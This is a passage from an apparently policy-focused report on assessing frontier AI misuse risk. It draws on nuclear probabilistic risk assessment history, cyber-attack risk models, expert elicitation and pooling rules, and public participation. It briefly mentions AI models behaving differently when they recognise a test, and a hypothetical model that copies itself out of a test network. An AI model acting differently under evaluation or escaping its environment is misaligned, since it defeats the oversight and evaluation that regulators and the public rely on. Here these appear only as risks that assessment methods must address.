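The study's most useful finding was that small leaks, human error and shared faults contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. It also contradicted the common assumption that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event.

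The executive summary instead emphasized that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a falling meteorite was, and that someone living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year. According to notes under the charts, the probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. In the pump example, missing one connection would produce a larger error than that.

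### The review, the withdrawal and the accident

In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, asked the NRC for a new summary of the study, written by independent experts. The NRC instead appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, who spent a year reviewing the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the event-tree and fault-tree method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow, partly because of thin data, poor statistics and inadequate treatment of shared faults. They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method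 could ever show with high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was far below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

The AEC had circulated a draft for outside comment in 1974. The study team received about 90 letters and published its responses in an appendix to the final report. Lewis and colleagues still called the peer review defective, because reviewers could not trace the calculations through the report and the study team had ignored or evaded some of the reviewers' good points.

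Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* estimated that, most likely, the study's average estimates of risk were 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. If the study had instead understated the risk, it was by a factor of less than 4. The Lewis group had refused to say whether the estimates were too high or too low, so the two reviews agreed only that the study had claimed too much precision.

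On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings. Its chairman's statement to Congress, Hendrie (1979), withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable. It also supported wider use of the method, but the *New York Times* headline was "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". In reply to a letter dated 23 January, the NRC explained that it had not withdrawn its support for the study. Tom Murley, a former official, recalled in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

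On 28 March, ten weeks after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, but the control panel indicated that it was closed, and the operators turned off pumps that the core needed. The study had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as important. Both major inquiries into the accident recommended wider use of the study's method, known generally as probabilistic risk assessment.

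The NRC adopted the method gradually. In 1988 it asked the operator of every plant to look for weaknesses in it, and it issued a rule on total loss of power, which the study had identified as a danger 13 years earlier. A new study of five plants in 1990 put the chance of a core melt between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per plant per year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006). The 1975 figure of 1 in 20,000 lies inside that range, which gives it some support, though the newer figures also came from models and the plants had changed since 1975. In 1995 the NRC adopted a general policy of using the method more.

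The discredited summary very probably delayed the use of a sound method, but it is hard to say by how long. The formal withdrawal held back use for only about two months before the accident revived interest. But the argument over the summary had begun in 1975, and in 1978 Lewis and colleagues found that the NRC's priorities still did not reflect the study's findings on small leaks and human error. Other things also slowed adoption. AEC staff had doubted since the 1960s that they had enough data, and methods for fires and earthquakes needed years of further work. Some use of the method continued during the dispute, when Saul Levine, who had run the study day to day, launched research to fill its gaps.

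It is also unclear whether using the study sooner would have prevented the Three Mile Island accident. The study examined a different reactor design, and Bartel notes that it did not identify a case in which operators misread a meter and turned off the pumps. Even so, more attention to small leaks might have helped.

A better-designed commission could have prevented much of this. The sound ranking of causes and the unreliable overall risk figure were published together, with a reassuring message. Reporting them separately, each with its own statement of confidence, would have made it easier to drop the figure and keep the ranking. The commissioning body should also ask outsiders to review the summary, since it is the only part most policymakers read.

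### From test scores to estimates of harm

An AI assessor faces the same difficulty with less data, because there are no failure rates for criminals. A test score informs only one step of a risk model like the hospital one, and someone has to estimate the rest. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes the result weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

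*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), whose corresponding author works at SaferAI, tries to fill in the missing steps. It contains nine risk models, each for a different kind of cyber-attack. Human experts and AI models simulating experts estimated how the factors in each risk model would change with an AI's scores on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. A computer simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty. The results suggested that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and lets attackers reach more targets, though how it helped differed between the nine risk models.

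The hospital example can show how such a simulation works. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident in each of these ranges: 100 to 400 serious attempts a year, a share of 0.33 to 0.75 using the model, and a rise in the success rate of 0.01 to 0.09. The middle values are still 200, 0.5 and 0.03, which give three extra attacks. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value for each input, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and follow lognormal distributions, the results are:

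- 90% of the runs give between 0.8 and 12 extra attacks a year.
- 69% of the runs exceed the regulator's limit of two.
- About two-thirds of the spread comes from the success rate, so a test with active defenders is the best way to narrow it.

The range is very wide, but the estimate is good enough for this decision. The regulator had decided to ask for identity checks if the chance of exceeding two was above one in three, and the estimated chance is 69%.

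The inputs may also be connected, like the two pumps. If a model makes attacks more successful, more criminals may use it, and they may attack more often. If the three inputs always rise and fall together, the range widens to between 0.3 and 27 extra attacks, and the chance of exceeding two falls to 62%. That is still enough to justify identity checks, but a regulator that needed 90% confidence would not have it whether the inputs were independent or fully connected.

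These models have not been through anything like the Lewis review, and nobody has yet compared their estimates with a count of real attacks. Agreement between human and simulated experts would be weak evidence, because the AI models learned from much of the same literature. The tests can also stop being informative, because once the best AI models solve nearly every task, their scores are almost the same even if one is much more dangerous.

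*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nuclear method needs changing. Engineers can divide a power system into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can do that with a large AI model. The model may also fail in ways that no diagram includes, and its behaviour can change with each new release. The paper recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and writing down every assumption. Broad bands avoid false precision, but some decisions need more detail. From a band of 1 to 10 extra attacks, the hospital regulator cannot tell whether the figure is above two, but can see that hospitals deserve attention before a risk in the band of 0.01 to 0.1.

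The SaferAI project, like Wisakanto and colleagues, favours putting numbers on AI risk, but the two groups are not fully independent. The acknowledgements in SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), list Wisakanto and one of those colleagues, Richard Mallah, for advice or review.

Wisakanto's team also wants absolute estimates of risk that regulators can compare. The NRC was more cautious in 1979, when it let staff use the method to compare designs or rank accident causes, but not to estimate absolute failure rates without adequate data. AI regulators would do well to start the same way, because comparisons often hold even when the inputs are wrong. In the hospital model, identity checks that cut the share of attempts using the model from 0.5 to 0.1 remove 80% of the extra attacks, whether the true number of extra attacks is 1 or 12. The regulator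 still has to know that the checks would work that well.

If risk assessments leave out numbers, as some people therefore recommend, regulators still rely on guesses about criminals and defenders when they act. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) likewise noted that, for reactors, probabilistic risk assessment often exposes gaps in knowledge that were already there.

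### Matching the evidence to the action

A sensible rule is to require more evidence for actions that cost more or are harder to undo. The earlier example of a model in use for 12 months can be used to test this rule. The quick test gives a result at month 1, a perfect assessment arrives at month 6, and a dangerous model does 10 units of harm a month. The regulator is considering a measure that prevents all of the harm and costs *C* units a month. Let *q* be the probability that the model is dangerous, given the quick test's result.

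If the regulator can lift the measure at month 6, it should act at month 1 when *q* is above *C*/10. If the measure has to stay until the model leaves use, acting now costs 11*C*. Waiting costs an expected 50*q* in harm over five months, plus 6*Cq* for imposing the measure later if the model proves dangerous. The regulator should then act only if

*q* > 11*C* / (50 + 6*C*).

| Monthly cost of the measure | Chance of danger needed if the regulator can lift it | Chance of danger needed if it must stay |
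|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 40% | 59% |
| 5 units | 50% | 69% |
| 8 units | 80% | 90% |

As the rule predicts, a measure needs a higher probability of danger to justify it if it costs more or can't be reversed. If the starting probability is 30%, as before, one warning from the quick test raises the chance of danger to 63%. That justifies a measure costing 5 units if the regulator can lift it later, but not if it is permanent. A second warning from an equally good test with independent errors would raise the chance to 87%, which would justify every measure in the table except the permanent one costing 8 units. But if both tests leave out defenders, they may make the same mistake, and the chance could still be close to 63% after the second warning.

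A regulator might ask for identity checks after one round of automated tests, if the results are reported with a range that reflects their uncertainty. Before imposing a year-long restriction, it could require a test with active defenders and ask a second team to repeat the main result. An order to withdraw the model would also need an independent review of how the assessor converted test scores into estimates of harm.

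The rule gives the wrong answer if the regulator counts only its own actions as irreversible. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, whereas delaying publication is not, so demanding near-certainty before asking for a delay would get the rule backwards. Severe harm can be irreversible too, as when patients die during an attack while the regulator waits for better evidence. Like the evidence dilemma, this is a reason to count the harm from waiting, which the formula includes as 50*q*.

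The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a similar rule. In its 1995 policy on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), it promised to require "PRA quality commensurate with the proposed application". It had already found that the studies plants carried out after 1988 to find weaknesses were not a complete basis for wider regulatory decisions. Anyone who wanted to use those studies for something else had to show they were good enough for that purpose. This is evidence that a regulator can work with such a rule, but not that the rule improved its decisions.

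### Fixing the standard before the result

A regulator could abuse a flexible standard. Suppose the hospital assessment estimates a 69% chance of more than two extra attacks. A regulator that wants to avoid a dispute with the company could call identity checks expensive and require an 80% chance before acting, while one that wants to look tough could call them cheap and require only 40%. Either could claim to be following the standard, and a company that expects this has little reason to accept the outcome.

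The commission can prevent most of this by setting the standard before anyone sees the scores. For each option, it should state the probability that would justify the action, the tests that count towards it and the review those tests must pass. The hospital regulator had already set a threshold of one in three for identity checks. It could add a threshold of 90% for withdrawal, require a second team to repeat the tests, and publish both thresholds. By contrast, the NRC issued detailed instructions on how staff could use the results of the *Reactor Safety Study* more than three years after publication, during a public argument about those results.

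If the regulator fixes the standard early, some of the argument over it will happen before the assessment begins. Companies will lobby for a high standard while the regulator is drafting the commission, and they will supply many of the cost figures that determine how high it should be. But nobody will know the assessment's result at that stage, so it will be harder to tailor the standard to it.

A test may also reveal a danger that no one listed in the commission, such as a model that copies itself out of the test network. The regulator shouldn't ignore the danger for that reason. It can take a temporary measure, explain in writing why the existing standard didn't fit, and set a new standard before ordering the next test.

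## Combining experts from different disciplines

To work out the chance of more than two extra attacks a year, the hospital assessor has to combine several estimates, and few people know enough to make all of them well.

### Which field knows which step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* builds each of its nine risk models from the same four parts: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. It then splits the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and locking its files. An attack has to get through every step, so small improvements compound. If each of five steps works 80% of the time, the attack has a 33% chance of success. If AI raises each step to 90%, the attack's chance rises to 59%.

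Taking the hospital estimate apart in a similar way gives questions for several professions:

| Part of the estimate | Example question | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Does solving 60 test tasks mean the model can handle a real hospital network? | Machine-learning researchers and security practitioners |
| Access | How many criminals could get past the model's safeguards? | Machine-learning researchers who test safeguards |
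| Attempts | Would easier attacks attract new criminals? | Economists and criminologists |
| Success | Would hospital staff notice the intruder in time? | Security practitioners and hospital IT staff |
| Damage | What does a week without patient records cost? | Health economists and doctors |
| Remedy | May a provider demand identity documents, and would criminals use stolen ones? | Lawyers and criminologists |

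The SaferAI-led project behind the nine models approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine of them agreed to estimate the numbers for one model, a ransomware attack on smaller companies. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chances of success. This may be because the questions about quantities were outside their field. But estimates of quantities would probably vary more in any panel, because a probability can't exceed 100% and the number of attackers has no such limit. Asking economists the same questions would help to separate the two explanations.

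### Separate chapters or one estimate

Hiring experts from every relevant discipline doesn't guarantee that they will produce a joint estimate. The AI Office's contractors, for example, range from virology specialists to evaluation engineers, but they still have to agree on what they are estimating.

The easiest arrangement is to give each expert a chapter. This works well for a broad survey of the evidence, and readers can see which field each claim comes from. But multiplying numbers from different chapters can give a wrong answer even when each chapter is correct, because the experts may have made different assumptions. Suppose a security expert writes that criminals with unrestricted use of the model succeed in 10% of attempts, up from 2% without it. An economist writes that half of the 200 yearly attempts would involve the public version of the model, which has safeguards. Multiplying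 the two gives 200 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 8 extra successful attacks a year. If only one in five of those users can get past the safeguards, and the rest gain nothing, the answer is 1.6, which is below the regulator's limit of two.

Experts who build one estimate together agree on the scenario before anyone gives a number. They would notice that "using the model" meant two different things and add a separate term for access.

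Whoever runs a mixed panel also has to decide which experts estimate which factors. In the SaferAI project, each expert estimated all the panel's factors, and each run of the simulation took all its values from one person. This keeps an expert's assumptions consistent from one step to the next, but in a mixed panel it would require lawyers, for example, to estimate how often malware fails. A reasonable compromise is for each group to estimate only the factors it knows, while everyone can question the assumptions that connect them.

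### Structured elicitation, step by step

Structured elicitation is a set procedure for collecting experts' estimates, designed partly to stop the most senior or talkative person from deciding the result. In the hospital case it could go like this:

1. The assessor writes a question with its conditions stated: "Out of 100 serious attempts on a mid-sized hospital by criminals with full use of this model, how many would succeed?"
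2. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible number, a highest, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies between the two ends.
3. The assessor shares the answers and the reasons for them, without names, and the experts discuss them.
4. Each expert privately revises their answer or keeps it.
5. The assessor pools the final answers by a rule chosen in advance.

The best-known procedure for combining expert judgments is the Delphi method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. SaferAI used a variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which asks each expert for a four-part answer. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, asking for answers in this form reduces overconfidence. Experts use the discussion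 step to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence rather than to reach agreement.

The process is slow when done thoroughly. The ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert, and one model can take up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI therefore also tried having an AI model play five cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some places, the human panel's estimate of the added risk was more than ten times as high as the AI's. A regulator that can't find an economist should therefore be wary of using a simulated one. The project advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet, whether they came from people or from AI.

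A shorter version would fit into a quick screening of one or two weeks. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour online workshop about a single step, the creation of malware by a criminal group. They told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. For each of five increasingly difficult hacking puzzles, the experts then estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve. They spent 15 minutes on each puzzle, first estimating privately, then discussing and revising their estimates.

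The experts worked in two groups, which saw the same material and came to different conclusions. On the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the first group's average rose from 52% to 58% after discussion, while the second group's fell from 34% to 33%. The first group argued that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. The second argued that real malware work is messier than the puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of an AI model.

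Only five people gave estimates for that puzzle, so the numbers are weak evidence. But a single group might have settled on one of these views without hearing a good case for the other, and running two panels to guard against this takes little extra effort. Discussion can also expose misunderstandings. One expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle went from 75% to 30%, and the organisers found that some people had interpreted the early questions differently.

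### How the pooling rule can decide the outcome

Suppose a regulator will act if the chance of a serious attack is at least 10%. Three experts give final estimates of 1%, 5% and 30%. The simple average is 12%, so the regulator acts.

Another common rule averages the odds. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so the three experts' odds are 1/99, 1/19 and 3/7. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

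(1/99 × 1/19 × 3/7)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0611.

Odds of 0.0611 correspond to a probability of 0.0611/1.0611, or about 5.8%. Under this rule the regulator does nothing, although the experts and their answers are the same.

The arithmetic and geometric means are both defensible ways to combine the three experts' probabilities. The arithmetic mean, 12%, is correct if one of the experts has the right theory and each is equally likely to be that person. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are judging the same evidence and each estimate is too high or too low by some factor.

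The choice of rule also affects who can tip the result:

| Change in one answer | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 5.8% |
| The lowest answer falls from 1% to 0.01% | 11.7% | 1.3% |
| The highest answer rises from 30% to 60% | 22% | 8.5% |

If any expert answers zero, the geometric rule gives a combined estimate of zero, whatever the others answer. One expert's high estimate can raise a small panel's result above the threshold when the answers are combined by simple average.

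The commissioning body therefore has to fix the pooling rule and the threshold together, before it sees any answers. The simple average tends to give a higher estimate than other rules when the risk is small, but a regulator that wants to be cautious should openly lower the threshold instead of relying on the average to overstate the risk.

### Weighting experts by their performance

Both of those rules treat the experts as equals. Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers are known to the analyst but not to them. For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

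*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) explains how the method scores experts. Over 20 questions, about one true answer should fall below a perfectly calibrated expert's range, one above it and nine in each half of it. The calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. The method weights each expert by this score multiplied by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

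Experts' weights can be very unequal. An expert gets a calibration score of 0.62 if two true answers fall below their ranges and two fall above, but only 0.006 if four fall below and four above. If two such experts give equally narrow ranges, the first has about 100 times the weight of the second.

In the example with three experts, weights of 60%, 30% and 10% for the lowest, middle and highest answers give a pooled estimate of 5.1%. Reversing the weights gives 19.6%. Because the weights depend on the test questions, the choice of questions can determine whether the regulator acts, as can the choice of pooling rule.

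*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison across 45 studies in which Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44, and higher than both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. This is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because the comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same questions that had set the weights. A fairer test would use some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to compare the results.

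Critics also doubt that a short test can tell good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who consider ten questions too few and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Calleo adds that the test questions are often related. If several of them concern cybercrime in different countries in the same year, one unusual year can make a good expert look wrong on all of them. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, sets of 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. However, assuming moderate overlap between questions made little difference in most of 45 published studies, moving more than 5% of the weight in 29%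 to 44% of them.

On a mixed panel, whoever writes the test partly decides which discipline counts most, because questions about hospital break-ins favour security practitioners and questions about AI benchmarks favour machine-learning researchers. The assessor could set separate questions and weights for each part of the risk model. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports good results from weighting by subject, but its experts were language models, and equal weights also did well until the panel included unreliable models.

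Weighting experts equally is the safer default for a first panel on frontier AI, because few questions in the field have known answers. The assessor can still use test questions to find people whose ranges are much too narrow and show them their results before they give their estimates.

### Two Delphi studies on AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Some were invited or referred, and others nominated themselves. In three online rounds between September and November 2025, they gave ratings and reasons, saw other participants' anonymous answers and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

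For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed pragmatic, affordable safeguards, the averages stayed above 10% for five risks and at 5% or more for all 24.

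The 21% covers the chance of a large financial loss as well as the chance of a million deaths. The figures are simple averages, which high answers pull upwards, and the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. If their answers were combined differently, some of the 18 risks might well fall below 10%.

The experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They considered users and the public most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with most exactly at the median. For vulnerability, 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings met that standard, but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones did. The researchers set no such standard for severity.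 They report agreement at the end of the study but not how much the answers changed between rounds, so it is unclear whether the experts persuaded one another or had agreed from the start.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except when naming their top concerns. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that people cannot interpret. The severity ranking therefore compares answers from different groups of people, and it is closer to a set of separate estimates than to a joint one. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, compared with twentieth for severity. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Only 4% of the participants who gave an employer worked at frontier AI companies, and 5% worked in government.

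A Policy Delphi is meant to map disagreements about policy instead of reducing them. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used one to study European AI governance in mid-2024. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part, from universities, think tanks, EU institutions and industry. The first round had 22 participants and the second had 19, but only 12 took part in both. The second round had new questions, and participants were not invited to revise earlier answers, so the study cannot show whether views converged.

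Its main finding was a gap between what the experts wanted and what they expected. In the first round, 86% thought strong global AI governance by 2030 was desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. The experts ranked enforcement resources for the AI Office and national authorities as most important for keeping the AI Act up to date, ahead of legal features such as a technology-neutral definition of AI. In the second round, 80% opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one respondent came from industry.

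No regulator commissioned either study. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the larger one and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis. The Policy Delphi received an EU research grant, and five policymakers from the Commission and the European Parliament answered in each round, so some officials may have picked up ideas from it. Neither paper mentions an official decision that drew on its results.

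The clearest use of the larger study so far is in research. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared the study's ratings with 684 federal documents on AI. It found that finance and health care received relatively little attention for sectors that the experts considered highly vulnerable. Four people worked on both the paper and the Delphi study, so this is weak evidence of wider interest.

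A regulator would struggle to base an order on either study because the category "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national weapons programmes and lone hackers, and no single safeguard deals with both.

### What to tell a decision-maker when experts disagree

In the malware workshop, two experts gave a final answer of 33% on the fourth puzzle and the other three answered 55% or 60%. The average was 48%, which none of them had answered, just as no expert held the average view when the group split between zero and six extra attacks.

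Reporting a range of 33% to 60% is more honest, but setting out the two positions explains the disagreement and suggests how to resolve it. The groups disagreed about whether skill at puzzles carries over to messy, real work. A controlled study could test this by having people build harmless stand-ins for malware with and without AI. Murray and colleagues similarly recommended tests closer to real use rather than more puzzles.

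A regulator with a threshold needs a pooled figure as well as the experts' positions, because an official given only the positions could adopt the more convenient one. The report should begin with the pooled figure under the agreed rule, then list the individual answers and the reasons for them. For the three experts above, it might read: "12% under the agreed rule, and 5.8% under the main alternative. The expert who answered 30% thinks hospitals rarely notice intruders. The other two think most hospitals do." The regulator can then act on the 12%, but the second figure shows that the result depends on the rule, which is a good reason to choose a measure it can later lift and to pay for a test with active defenders.

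The assessor should describe the positions without naming who holds them, since anonymity makes it easier to be frank. Labelling positions by discipline is useful only if the panel is large enough that the label doesn't identify anyone, as "the legal view" would on a panel with one lawyer.

Some disagreements should not go into a pooled figure. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts' disagreements about who is vulnerable were largely factual, so better evidence could settle them. Disagreements about who is responsible depended more on values. If a lawyer thinks AI companies should pay for hospitals' extra defences and an economist thinks hospitals should, averaging their answers would hide a political choice. Officials should make that choice, just as they should set the limit on acceptable harm, and they can also consult people outside the panel.

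## Involving companies, outside groups and the public

In a participatory assessment, people other than the assessor and the commissioning body help shape the question, the evidence or the conclusions. Many consultations go by that name although outsiders can only comment on a finished draft. It is therefore worth asking what participants can change:

| What participants can change | In the hospital case |
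|---|---|
| The question | Patients ask the assessor to count cancelled operations as well as successful attacks |
| The evidence | Hospital IT staff correct an assumption about when anyone watches the network |
| The weighing of harms | Patients, hospitals and security firms discuss whether two extra attacks a year are tolerable |
| The wording | The provider asks for a clearer sentence in the finished report |

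A single piece of evidence from an outsider can transform the estimate. Suppose the assessor thinks that criminals using the model succeed in 3% of attempts when staff are watching the network and 10% when nobody is. Nobody watches at weekends. If attempts are spread evenly over the week, the average success rate *p₁* is 0.05, which gives the familiar three extra attacks a year. A hospital IT manager then points out that criminals prefer to attack at weekends. If they all do, *p₁* is 0.10 and the estimate rises to eight. (The rate without the model comes from past attacks, so it already reflects the criminals' timing.)

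A regulator should tell participants at the start which of these things they can change. A 2008 review for the US National Academies said the power to define the questions is critical, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*. The review also warned that agencies harm themselves in the long term if they invite participation without being committed to using it.

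### Alternating analysis and deliberation

The best-known argument for involving outsiders early is in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996), by a committee of the National Research Council. The Red Book had treated the last step of a risk assessment as a summary of the science. The 1996 committee thought that even an excellent summary was little help if the science addressed the wrong question. The report's opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, gives the example of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government wanted to bury nuclear waste. Researchers spent years studying possible leaks, but those studies could not answer many Nevadans' objection that their state had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear test site.

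The committee distinguished analysis, in which experts answer factual questions with repeatable methods, from deliberation, in which people discuss an issue, reflect on it and try to persuade one another. It wanted the two to alternate. Participants first deliberate about what to study, the analysis then gives them facts to discuss, and their discussion raises new questions for the analysts.

EPA had to propose limits on the by-products of chlorine and other disinfectants in drinking water by 1994, but feared that a rule based on poor data would not survive in court. In 1992 and 1993 it invited the affected groups to negotiate, with a technical committee to analyse the risks. The negotiators soon found that they knew too little about the quality of untreated water in different regions. They proposed two rules, one setting provisional limits and one requiring large water suppliers to collect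 the missing data, and agreed to reconsider the limits a few years later.

The committee would let routine cases follow a standard procedure, without a negotiation each time, as long as the affected groups had helped to design it. In another chapter, *Deliberation*, it acknowledged that its approach could cost more, take longer and help people who benefit from delay. These are serious drawbacks for an AI regulator with three weeks until a release.

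*Understanding Risk* gives three reasons for broad participation: citizens have a right to take part in public decisions, outsiders know things that specialists do not, and people may be more willing to accept a decision they helped to make. The right to take part doesn't depend on results, but researchers can test whether participation leads to better information, decisions that better reflect public values, and more acceptance. Little evidence was available when the report was published in 1996, and many of its own examples had not been carefully evaluated.

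### Testing the three benefits

The evidence is strongest that outside participants contribute useful information. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) examined 239 published cases of participation in US environmental decisions. In 49 of the 58 cases that could be scored on this, participants added information that would otherwise have been missing. They contributed to the technical analysis in 44 of 70. On the Buffalo River in New York, for example, a citizens' committee pushed for better data on water quality.

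Those results may not carry over to frontier AI. More than 80% of the cases concerned a single site or geographic feature, such as a polluted property or a park, where residents have obvious local knowledge. Many participants also had technical expertise. In about 40% of the cases with data on this, most participants had substantial technical knowledge, and in only about 15% did participants have little. These participants were more like the hospital IT manager than a random member of the public. People may also be more likely to write up successful cases, though Beierle checked for this and thought it had little effect on the main conclusions.

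It is harder to test whether participation leads to a better reflection of public values, because nobody can measure which values are right. The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter of the 2008 review, describes experiments in which random samples of people received balanced briefings, discussed a policy and questioned experts. The people who learned the most changed their opinions the most. In another experiment, people said how much they would pay to plant trees to offset carbon emissions. Those who discussed it in small groups considered more issues and relied less on their existing leanings, but the average amount stayed the same. If a regulator asks the public how many extra attacks are tolerable, people may therefore give more considered answers after a discussion, though the average answer may not change.

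The evidence on acceptance is mixed. In one experiment, 378 people read about a plan to use a nuclear generator on a space mission. Those who read that the public had helped make the decision supported it more than those who read that experts had made it, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. This shows that people like to hear that the public took part, but not that taking part improved anything. A regulator could get the same effect by exaggerating how much the public had done.

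Another study compared eight EPA rules negotiated with affected groups to six written in the usual way. Participants rated the negotiated rules and process better on 13 of 15 measures, but the negotiated rules led to as many lawsuits. In a comparison of 30 estuaries, people in the 20 with a participatory planning programme reported more trust and fairness but cooperated less in practice. The estuaries that joined the programme may have had harder problems to begin with.

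The National Academies review found that more participation usually went with better results but sometimes made them worse. Much of the evidence consists of participants' own ratings, and researchers who favour participation may be more likely to study it. The finding most relevant to commissioned assessments comes from research on global environmental problems such as climate change and ozone depletion, where assessments that involved their intended users more seemed to have more influence on policy. However, officials may also take more part in assessments they already plan to use.

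### Britain's inquiry into genetically modified crops

In 1998 the British government's wildlife adviser, English Nature, warned that genetically modified (GM) crops designed to survive weedkiller might harm farmland wildlife. The government ordered farm-scale trials, and campaigners tried to destroy some of the crops. Trust in official science was already low after the crisis over "mad cow" disease. In 2001 an advisory commission with members from different sides of the dispute recommended a public debate. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced one in May 2002, along with a science review and a study of costs and benefits.

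Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) were the official evaluators of GM Nation?, a public debate about GM crops, which they describe in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. An independent board with members from across the spectrum of opinion ran the debate. In November 2002, nine workshops of 16 to 20 people explored how people thought about GM crops, so that the public could help set the debate's questions. Eight of the workshops were made up of people not already involved in the issue.

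The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. About 20,000 people came to more than 600 meetings, from large national events to evenings run by local groups, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. Anyone could take part, so people with strong opinions were probably overrepresented. As a check, the organisers recruited 77 people from a broad range of backgrounds, who met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject and then met again.

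Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the science review. According to *The GM Science Review* (Dalton, 2003), it was meant to cover the areas of public concern, and a report on those concerns influenced its questions. The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit studied the costs and benefits of growing or not growing GM crops over the next 10 to 15 years. Beckett (2003) told Parliament that the unit's report made no specific recommendations.

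The farm trials compared GM and conventional varieties in two halves of the same field. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *fst journal* (2004), researchers measured the weeds and small creatures in each half. They did not test whether the crops were safe to eat or more productive.

Beckett gave the government's decision on 9 March 2004. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, includes her summary of the evidence:

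| Strand | Main findings | What the decision did with it |
|---|---|---|
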